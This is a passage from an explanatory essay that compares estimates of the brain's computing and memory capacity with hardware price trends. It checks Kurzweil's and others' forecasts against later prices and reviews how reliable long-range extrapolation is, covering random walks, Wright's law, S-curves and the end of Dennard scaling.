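| Ralph Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 operations |
| Robert Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | About 10^17 operations, at 5 bits per signal |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Max Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 10^13–10^15 FLOP/s |

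The six estimates share one method, so they are not fully independent, and Carlsmith warns that none of them is a good guide if that method is wrong.

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ most in the firing rate they assume. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated from the cortex's energy supply that its neurons average about 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates, perhaps because researchers tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy argument and settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. By that estimate, the rates Bostrom and Kurzweil used were at least 100 times too high.

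Carlsmith assigned one floating-point operation to each signal, because the simplest model of a synapse adds a fixed number to the voltage of the receiving cell. He thought eight bits of precision would be enough. Other researchers think a synapse does more. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, allowed 40 operations per spike to capture how the effect of a signal rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Some simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. That takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, which must be multiplied by the number of operations per update to get the total.

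### Moravec's retina

Moravec estimated speed without counting synapses. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because physiologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. His calculation in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* has four steps:

1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
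2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The first three steps compare a piece of nerve tissue with programs that people had actually written, which estimates based on counting synapses could not do. The fourth assumes that every cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million). Scaling by neurons instead of volume lowers the threshold to 10^12 instructions a second, a hundredth of the figure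 he published.

The published figure amounts to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does without simulating each one.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took Deep Blue's close match with Kasparov as support for the retina calculation. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction,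 and a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible if Deep Blue had been ten times slower.

Other calculations of this type gave similar results. Merkle got 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second from the retina. Kurzweil got 10^14 from a model of how the brain locates sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. Carlsmith still gave this approach less weight than counting spikes, because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and no one can be sure that the programs reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells need more computation than Moravec allowed for.

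His threshold is in instructions per second, while modern hardware is priced per FLOP/s. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) converted his 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers. Renting that much computing cost about $3 an hour in 2015. At the same prices, the three brain simulations that experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible would have cost from $100,000 an hour for the least demanding to $1 trillion an hour for the most demanding.

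### What people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated the brain's memory in 1986 from what people could recall and recognise, without counting any cells. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short pieces of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory would raise the score. Comparing these scores with those of people who had not seen or heard the material separated memory from good guessing. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided it by the time spent studying.

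Landauer found a rate close to two bits a second for every kind of material, which over a lifetime comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer also tried other methods, including a dictionary study of how many words Stanford students knew, and that all gave the same order of magnitude. The paper's own estimate for everything an adult knows about the English language is about 12.5 million bits (range 0.8 million to 41 million), or about one per cent of Landauer's total.

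At one bit per synapse, the brain holds 10^14 bits, 100,000 times what Landauer found. Part of the gap arises because he did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. A robot that replaces a builder or a cleaner would need such skills more than a memory for pictures. Merkle offered another explanation, that the brain is highly redundant, so many synapses may add nothing to its capacity. A brain may also need far more hardware to find and use a memory than an engineer would need to store it.

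The choice between these measures matters more to a RAM forecast than any dispute about synapse counts. A factor of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings, which takes 25 years at RAM's long-run rate and 71 years at its rate after 2010. Ordinary computers also passed Landauer's threshold long ago. By Marshall Brain's figures, a typical home machine had 128 megabytes of RAM in 2002, or about 10^9 bits. Merkle had concluded in 1988 that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if someone knew how to organise it. If he was right, the price of memory was no longer the obstacle, and its trend could not be used to predict when such a machine would arrive.

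### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his review, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. This question is easier to answer than how many FLOP/s are necessary. He compared it to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. An engineer can learn that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not whether a better design would need far fewer.

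His preferred method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between cells. Synapses account for 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, as in the table above. After allowing for learning and for the processes that determine whether a neuron fires, he considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible for the whole brain. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Marshall Brain had given the same figure in 2003 without a calculation.

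Carlsmith used physics to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who had no connection with the memory experiments, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most about 2 × 10^22 erasures a second. Carlsmith put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

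These probabilities are one person's judgment. Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, and he acknowledged that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Some of them assumed a simple model of the neuron was enough until evidence showed it needed more detail, while others wanted evidence before leaving out any of the biology. Neuroscientists cannot yet settle the disagreement by experiment, because they have no way to record from all of a neuron's synapses at once.

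Existing hardware already covered most of Carlsmith's range of estimates when he published it. Nvidia's V100 chip delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for $1 billion. Carlsmith did not conclude that human-level AI was near, since a machine also needs enough memory, fast access to it, and software that someone has to create. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the estimates to forecast the cost of training AI systems, an approach that the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later criticised.

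### Synapses, transistors and parameters

Popular comparisons often equate one synapse with one transistor. A V100 has about 21 billion transistors, so matching the brain's 10^14 synapses would take some 4,700 chips, costing about $47 million. Those chips would perform nearly 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, almost 500 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Ten V100s, costing $100,000, would match that estimate. The two prices are nearly nine doublings apart, or 22 years if computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.

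Comparing the number of transistors with the number of synapses is misleading, mainly because transistors are much faster. Transistors in a processor can switch billions of times a second, while an average synapse receives perhaps one spike a second or fewer, so counting parts leaves out a factor of a billion or more. However, a transistor does much less than a synapse each time it acts. One floating-point addition takes many transistors, while a synapse does something like an addition and also stores the number it adds.

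That double role is difficult to reproduce on a conventional computer, which has to fetch most of its data from memory chips. Reading 10^14 one-byte weights once a second requires 100 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and bandwidth per dollar has improved much more slowly than peak speed. When the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

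It is also hard to tell what a system can do from the number of its parts. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which biologists had mapped by 1986. Any laptop has vastly more transistors. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor in which they could observe and alter every transistor. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

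Comparisons between the brain and current AI usually match synapses with parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A parameter resembles a synaptic weight because both set how strongly one unit affects another. The largest language models with published counts have on the order of a trillion (10^12) parameters, while a human brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses.

A model with 10^12 parameters has about one per cent as many adjustable connections as a brain, but this ratio doesn't measure their relative ability. At 16 bits per parameter, the model holds about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is a thirtieth of the brain's capacity at 4.7 bits per synapse but 16,000 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Models of this size write computer programs and answer specialist questions better than most people can, but they still can't clean a bathroom. A network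 can therefore do a good deal of paid work with far fewer adjustable connections than a brain has. That counts against treating 10^14 parameters as a minimum for such work, though it doesn't show how many the remaining jobs require.

### What a wrong threshold costs

In the panel discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that it would hardly matter. If his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, the forecast date would be delayed by nine years, by a factor of a million, 17 years, and by a factor of a billion, 26 years.

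The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If the true threshold is k times the assumed one, the forecaster has to wait for another log₂(k) doublings of price-performance. With a doubling time of D years,

delay = log₂(k) × D.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the error, so even a large error adds a manageable number of years. But the delay is also proportional to D, and Kurzweil's figures imply a D of about 0.87 years, or ten and a half months. That is slightly shorter than the 11 months Nordhaus measured for 1985 to 1995, the fastest decade in his data. The table compares it with the 1.7 years Epoch AI found for recent purchases of AI chips and the 2.5 years two studies found for the FP32 speed of GPUs.

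| Threshold too low by a factor of | Delay at 0.87 years | Delay at 1.7 years | Delay at 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 9 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 12 years | 23 years | 33 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 34 years | 50 years |
| 1 billion | 26 years | 51 years | 75 years |

A thousandfold error in the threshold therefore shifts the date of hardware parity by 17 to 25 years at modern rates. The two ends of Carlsmith's plausible range differ by a factor of 10,000, which is also a row in the table, so a forecaster who accepts that range cannot fix the date to within two decades, even with a perfectly known price trend. If the true threshold is a thousandth of the assumed one, parity comes 17 to 25 years earlier than forecast, and for some forecasts that date has already passed.

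The formula assumes that D stays constant throughout the delay, which becomes a less safe assumption as the delay grows. The risk is greatest for memory thresholds. At the 4.3-year doubling time that AI Impacts measured for RAM after 2010, a thousandfold error adds 43 years to the delay, more than the 37 years between the publication of *Robotic Nation* and the date it gave for a $1,000 brain.

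## How far a 25-year extrapolation can miss

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made one of the few brain-hardware forecasts precise enough to check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain has 100 trillion synapses holding ten bits each, or 10^15 bits in total. A billion bits of RAM (128 megabytes) cost about $200 in 1998, so 10^15 bits would have cost about $200 million. Kurzweil assumed that the memory a dollar buys would keep doubling every 18 months, and he forecast that the same amount would cost about $1,000 in 2023.

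His result is a little low, but this error is trivial compared with the error in the rate. Twenty-five years contain 16.7 doublings of 18 months each, which multiply the memory per dollar by 2^16.7, or about 104,000. Dividing $200 million by that gives $1,900, and the price would reach $1,000 about a year and a half later.

### A brain's worth of RAM in 2023

10^15 bits is 125,000 gigabytes. TrendForce (2023), a market research firm, put the spot price of a mainstream one-gigabyte memory chip at $1.454 in mid-September 2023. Companies buying the same kind of chip on contract paid $1.30, according to KED Global's *Average fixed transaction DRAM price in Sept bottoms out at $1.30*. Finished modules cost more per gigabyte. HotHardware's *DRAM Prices Are Still Plummeting With No End In Sight* reported a 32-gigabyte kit on sale in early 2023 for $114.99, its lowest price ever.

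| 2023 price | Per gigabyte | 125,000 gigabytes | Doubling time since 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, single chip | $1.30 | $163,000 | 2.4 years |
| Spot market, single chip | $1.45 | $182,000 | 2.5 years |
| Retail, 32-gigabyte kit | $3.59 | $449,000 | 2.8 years |

Kurzweil's predicted price was therefore too low by a factor of 160 to 450. Consumer prices rose nearly 90 per cent over the 25 years, so in 1998 dollars the factor is roughly 90 to 240. His starting price of $200 was probably a shop price, so the retail kit is the closest match, although it used DDR5, a newer type of memory that still sold at a premium.

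The choice of 2023 also helps him, because RAM was unusually cheap that year. In September 2021 the contract price of the same chip was $4.10, and a brain's worth of RAM would have cost about $510,000. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) put 64-gigabyte kits at $1,300 to $1,400 in September 2026. At that price, roughly $21 a gigabyte, a brain's worth would cost about $2.6 million.

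Kurzweil had good grounds for his 18-month doubling time, which matches the average that AI Impacts later measured over six decades of RAM prices. In 1998 he could not see that the price would fall by only 15 per cent a year after 2010. If RAM had followed its long-run rate until 2010 and the slower rate for the next 13 years, memory per dollar would have grown about 2,000-fold after inflation, and the brain's memory would have cost around $190,000 in 2023 money. That is very close to the spot price, so the slowdown alone accounts for nearly all of the forecast's error.

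From $182,000, the price still has to halve 7.5 times to reach $1,000. That would take until about 2042 at the average pace since 1998, and until about 2055 at the pace after 2010.

### A brain's worth of calculation in 2020

In the same book, Kurzweil also forecast speed. He wrote that $2,000 of neural-network chips performed about 2 billion calculations a second in 1997, or a million per dollar, and he expected the number per dollar to double every year. After 23 doublings, $2,000 of chips would perform 1.7 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2020, close to his estimate of 2 × 10^16 for the brain. Elsewhere in the book, he gave the price of a machine that matches a brain in about 2020 as $1,000.

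Recent evidence also supported annual doubling. HumanProgress, a website that collects data on living standards, gives the price of a billion FLOP/s as $18.7 million in 1984 and $640 in 2000, which implies a doubling time of 1.1 years. Nordhaus measured the same rate for the years after 1980.

The forecast can be checked against the A100, the data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. Epoch AI rates its performance per dollar at 63 per cent of an H100's at the H100's 2025 price, or about 24 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar. A thousand dollars' worth therefore performs 2.4 × 10^13 operations per second, about 1/800 of what Kurzweil forecast. Counting 8-bit operations would halve the shortfall, as would allowing the full $2,000.

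Speed per dollar had grown about 24,000-fold in 23 years, doubling every 1.6 years instead of every year. If RAM is measured by its spot price, doubling took about 60 per cent longer than Kurzweil assumed in both forecasts.

The gap has since narrowed. At the end of 2025, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought nearly 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second, and Kurzweil's figure was about 230 times higher. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as Epoch found for 2023 to 2025, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's figure in about 2039. Using a lower threshold would shrink the shortfall much faster than better chips can, since Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is a twentieth of Kurzweil's.

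### How an error in the rate compounds

A modest error in the assumed growth rate produces a large error in the final price because it compounds every year. If price-performance doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T years. The table applies this formula to Kurzweil's $200 million of memory over 25 years.

| Doubling time | Gain over 25 years | Price of 10^15 bits |
|---|---|---|
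| 1.5 years | 104,000 | $1,900 |
| 2 years | 5,800 | $35,000 |
| 2.5 years | 1,000 | $195,000 |
| 3 years | 320 | $620,000 |

If the cost of computing halves every 2 years instead of every 1.5, a dollar buys about 18 times less computing after 25 years. Few price records before 1998 were good enough to tell those two rates apart with any confidence, given how much published estimates of the trend differ.

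An error of δ in the slope b of the logarithmic fit makes the forecast price wrong by a factor of e^(δT) after T years. If the forecaster assumes a growth rate of 49 per cent a year and the true rate is about 42, the slope is off by 0.05. The price is then wrong by 28 per cent after five years, by 65 per cent after ten, and by a factor of 3.5 after 25. An error twice as large in the slope makes the 25-year price wrong by a factor of 12.

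Predicting roughly when hardware will become cheap is much easier than predicting what it will cost in a given year. A thousandfold fall in price takes 15 years at the fastest rate in the table and 30 at the slowest, so a doubling time twice as long only doubles the wait. This is why a forecast like Kurzweil's can miss the price by a factor of hundreds but the date by only a few decades.

Published error margins compound as well. Epoch estimates growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Over 25 years, the gain is about 2,200-fold at the low end, 21,000-fold at the central estimate and 318,000-fold at the high end. A thousandfold gain takes about 22 years at the low end and 14 at the high end.

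That interval comes from bootstrap resampling, in which the analyst refits the trend to many random selections from the same data. Resampling Epoch's 12 quarterly points measures how precisely they determine the rate for those three years, but does not test whether that rate will last. The rate changed even within the period. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more than those bought in 2024. Over 25 years, the first rate would multiply performance per dollar by less than 200 and the second by more than 10 million, so neither is a sound basis for a forecast of that length.

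### A random walk with drift

A forecast's margin of error needs to account for both changes in the rate at which costs fall and errors in measuring that rate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived such a margin from a simple model and tested it on the price histories of many technologies.

The usual approach fits a straight line and treats departures from it as temporary. If RAM is dear this year, the forecaster expects it to be back on the line later. Farmer and Lafond instead let every shock last. In their model,

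ln(price this year) = ln(price last year) + μ + n.

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock n is random, with mean zero and standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. A year without progress permanently raises the expected path of the price, and the forecaster then extrapolates from the new level.

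The best forecast for τ years ahead is then the latest log price plus τ times the estimated drift. To estimate the drift, the forecaster needs only the first and last prices in the record, because the changes in between add up to the total change.

Two errors enter the forecast. New shocks arrive each year, and after τ years their variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from a limited record. With m yearly changes to average, the estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the error by τ, so its variance grows by τ². The total is

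variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term dominates for short horizons, and the second dominates for horizons longer than the record. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) that this formula gives for the price of DRAM, whose volatility Farmer and Lafond estimate at 0.38. An entry of 4 means the price could easily turn out to be four times the forecast or a quarter of it.

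| Yearly changes in the record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 17 |
| 36 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 12 |

A longer record barely improves a five-year forecast, but it cuts the typical error at 25 years by two-thirds. Even a perfect estimate of the drift would leave an error of nearly a factor of seven, because the shocks of the next 25 years are unpredictable.

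Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which meant forecasting prices after a past year from the data available up to then and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. For the other 53, they based each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes, which let them make about 6,400 forecasts of up to 20 years from fairly short records.

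The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced this to shocks that carry over, so that one bad year makes another more likely. They assumed that 63 per cent of each year's shock repeats in the next, a figure they chose to fit the observed errors. The individual price records suggest a lower figure, about 25 per cent on average, but Farmer and Lafond rejected it because it predicted errors that were too small. The records are too short to establish which figure is right.

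Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, as expected if each technology keeps roughly the same drift and volatility. Farmer and Lafond detected no bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

This evidence is encouraging for forecasting the price of computing, but it has some gaps. Only four of the 53 technologies are electronic hardware, and most are chemicals. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 by looking at each full record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done, so the tests leave out technologies that looked promising and then stalled. Few of the records are long enough to test a 25-year forecast.

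### One 25-year interval, worked through

DRAM has one of the longest records in the collection, with 37 years of prices and so 36 yearly changes. Its drift is −0.45, equivalent to a doubling time of 1.5 years, and the interval for 25 years ahead follows in five steps:

1. The central forecast is a fall of 0.45 × 25 = 11.25 in the logarithm of the price. Memory per dollar grows by e^11.25, or about 77,000.
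2. The bracket in the variance formula is 25 + 25²/36 = 42.4.
3. Allowing for shocks that carry over raises this to about 79.
4. The standard deviation of the error is 0.38 × √79, or 3.4.
5. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 6.6 in logarithms and a factor of about 740 in price.

The gain could therefore be anywhere from a factor of about 100 to a factor of 57 million. For Kurzweil's $200 million of memory, the central estimate of the price after 25 years is $2,600, and the interval runs from $3.50 to $1.9 million.

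A price of $1,000 required a 200,000-fold gain, somewhat more than the model's central forecast. Under the model, the chance of a gain at least that large was just under 40 per cent, so his forecast was more likely to fail than to come true even if the trend he relied on was the right one. The actual gain, about 2,000-fold after inflation at the spot price, was 1.1 standard deviations below the central forecast. The chance of a gain that small or smaller was about one in seven.

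This test of the model is imperfect. DRAM chips only went on sale around 1970, so a 37-year record must include several years after 1998. A forecaster in 1998 would have had a shorter record and therefore a wider interval. Still, the calculation suggests that a 25-year RAM forecast can miss by a factor of 100 without anything extraordinary happening.

Transistor prices have been steadier, with a volatility of 0.24, and the same calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 60-fold either way. Most of the other technologies have much narrower intervals, but they also improve much more slowly. Across the collection, volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, for reasons Farmer and Lafond could only guess at. The future price of computing is therefore unusually uncertain because of the same fast progress that makes it attractive to extrapolate.

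### Progress by the calendar or by production

A trend line plotted against time treats progress as a result of time passing. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft depends instead on the total number built so far. Manufacturers learn by building aircraft, so each doubling of that total cuts the cost by the same percentage.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for forecasting cost by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law, in the general sense that cost falls exponentially with time, came close behind, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons. A close fit to past data is poor evidence that a rule will forecast well. A rule that Nordhaus had proposed, which combines time and production, fitted past data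 well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

The two leading rules perform alike because production itself tends to grow exponentially. Write Moore's law as price = B × e^(−rt), and suppose that total output x grows as x₀ × e^(gt). Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

price = B × (x/x₀)^(−r/g),

which is Wright's law with an exponent of r/g. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out decades earlier, and Nagy and colleagues found that the exponents in their data match the formula closely.

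Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose the price of a hypothetical memory chip falls with r = 0.45 while total output grows with g = 0.60, so that each doubling of output cuts the price by about 40 per cent. If output growth halves, Wright's law predicts that the rate of price decline will halve too, so the price will take 3.1 years to halve instead of 1.5. Moore's law predicts no change in the rate. Both rules fit a price record from the years of steady growth equally well, so a forecaster can't use that record to decide which to trust when the market matures.

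Wright's law does not solve the problem, because the forecaster must first predict 25 years of production. Agreement between the two rules does not offer much reassurance either, because they nearly always erred in the same direction and by a similar amount in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to the work of Farmer and Lafond.

### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

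Exponential growth in any physical quantity has to stop somewhere, and many technologies follow an S-curve, with rapid growth that slows towards a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve. If y is memory per dollar, k its early growth rate and L its ceiling, then

growth in y per year = k × y × (1 − y/L).

While y is a small fraction of the ceiling L, the last bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate is 99 per cent of k when y is 1 per cent of L, and still 90 per cent of k when y is 10 per cent of L. It drops to half of k only at the inflection point, where y reaches half of L and the curve begins to flatten.

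Suppose memory per dollar doubles every 1.5 years and an exponential forecast has reached a tenth of the logistic curve's ceiling. The logistic curve is then only 9 per cent below the forecast. DRAM prices commonly deviate from their trend by a third or more in one year, so no one could detect the difference. Five years later the forecast has reached the ceiling and is too high by a factor of two. After another ten years it is too high by a factor of 100.

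*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect early data may not reveal an S-curve's ceiling. Three exact points determine a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster already knows that the curve is logistic. The paper describes a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Two members with the same growth rate are identical until the lower one reaches half its ceiling, even if the other's ceiling is ten times as high, so no number of perfect measurements before then could distinguish them. The ceiling can be estimated only from later data. A price chart from the years of rapid growth can therefore give an accurate doubling time but no information about how many more doublings there will be.

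Fitting an S-curve instead of a straight line tends to produce the opposite error. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It also describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to find out how uncertain the estimated ceilings are.

Real forecasts have gone wrong in this way for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a July 2020 paper predicting that Covid-19 would infect a total of 14 million people worldwide. By the time they wrote, there had been at least ten times that many cases. In their simulated epidemic, curves fitted before the real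 inflection point kept placing it close to the date of the forecast.

In computing, one S-curve can follow another, which further complicates forecasts. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves are compatible with the record of transistor performance, and that many systems of growing complexity advance in separate phases. A long run of exponential progress may be a series of technologies, each of which levels off as the next takes over. Nordhaus found a slow decade between 1975 and 1985, just before the fastest one in his data. An S-curve fitted in 1985 would probably have shown computing close to its ceiling. The price series alone can't show whether the slowdown in RAM since 2010 is a similar lull or the approach to a limit.

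### What the trends got right

Two other forecasts from the same period, Moravec's of 1998 and Marshall Brain's of 2003, were much more accurate than Kurzweil's. Both were for whole computers. The table compares all three forecasts with the AI chips that $1,000 could buy.

| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Due | What $1,000 of AI chips delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Brain | 10^13 | 2020 | 2.4 × 10^13 (A100, 2020) |
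| Moravec | 10^14 | 2020s | 9 × 10^13 (average purchase, end of 2025) |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 2020 | 2.4 × 10^13 (A100, 2020) |

Brain's hardware forecast was right, and Moravec's is about on schedule. The comparison is generous because it counts peak 16-bit operations, which are less demanding than ordinary instructions, leaves out the price of the rest of the computer, and assumes someone could buy a tenth of an A100. On the other hand, $1,000 in 2025 is worth much less than the $1,000 these writers had in mind.

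Moravec's figure for the brain was 1/200 of Kurzweil's, which explains most of the difference between their results. Marshall Brain extrapolated for only 17 years, and his doubling time of 18 to 24 months was close to the actual rate. The compounding formula would predict both Brain's success and Kurzweil's failure.

Formal tests give similar support over short horizons. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the methods, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the data from those four years fell within their forecast intervals. The test did not cover the price of transistors.

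Extrapolations were too optimistic about RAM and calculation, but they can also be too pessimistic. The same review covers a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which forecasts based on expert judgment, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

Even a wide forecast range can distinguish one technology's prospects from another's. Over 150 years the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three with no long-term trend, while solar modules became some 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond calculated only a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Nagy and colleagues, using prices up to 2009, forecast that household solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents. That range is too wide for setting a budget,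 but with coal power at about 5 cents, it showed that solar had a serious chance of becoming cheaper. Expert judgment was no safer than extrapolation, since forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

For a forecast of hardware parity, the interval becomes more useful when the forecaster fixes the price and asks about the date. Suppose a brain's worth of memory has to become a thousand times cheaper. With the DRAM figures used above, including shocks that carry over, the chance that the price has fallen that far is:

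| Years ahead | Chance of a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 per cent |
| 15 | 47 per cent |
| 20 | 77 per cent |
| 25 | 90 per cent |

An interval that spans several powers of ten in price thus becomes a spread of about 15 years in the date. That is narrow enough to help someone decide whether to prepare for cheap hardware within a working lifetime, provided that RAM prices continue to follow their historical pattern.

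The slowdown after 2010 tests that condition. From 2010 to 2018 RAM per dollar grew less than fourfold, while the central forecast from the DRAM record would have been 37-fold. Under the model, a result at least this poor has about a 7 per cent chance. Among 53 technologies, three or four should do as badly by chance over any eight years, so the slowdown is weak evidence against the model. But the model cannot detect a ceiling, and if RAM per dollar has reached one, the dates in the table are too early.

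## Why computing costs stop falling or rise

A forecaster can't tell from past prices whether RAM has reached a ceiling, so they have to look at why computing got cheaper. For about forty years, the main reason was that manufacturers kept shrinking transistors. Smaller transistors were faster, used less energy and cost less. Those benefits faded at different times, and since 2025 demand from AI has also pushed up the price of memory.

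### Clock speeds stall

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. A circuit that switches f times a second uses power

P = C × V² × f,

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the circuit needs per volt. Shrinking divides C and V by k and lets the circuit switch k times as fast, so its power falls by k². Its area also falls by k². With k at about 1.4, a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, run them 40 per cent faster and give off no more heat.

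This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because designers could no longer lower the supply voltage. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the voltage at which it switches falls. With the supply voltage remaining near one volt, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the one it replaces, so twice as many transistors give off twice the heat.

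Growth in processor speed slowed abruptly as a result. Intel's Pentium 4 went from 1.5 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) in 2000 to 3.8 in 2004, when Intel cancelled the 4-gigahertz version. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. If speeds had kept rising 40 per cent every two years, they would have grown about thirtyfold in two decades.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. A neural network's work divides very well, so Marshall Brain's forecast for 2020 still came true for AI chips, even though he published it a year before Intel gave up on reaching 4 gigahertz.

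### Transistors stop getting much cheaper

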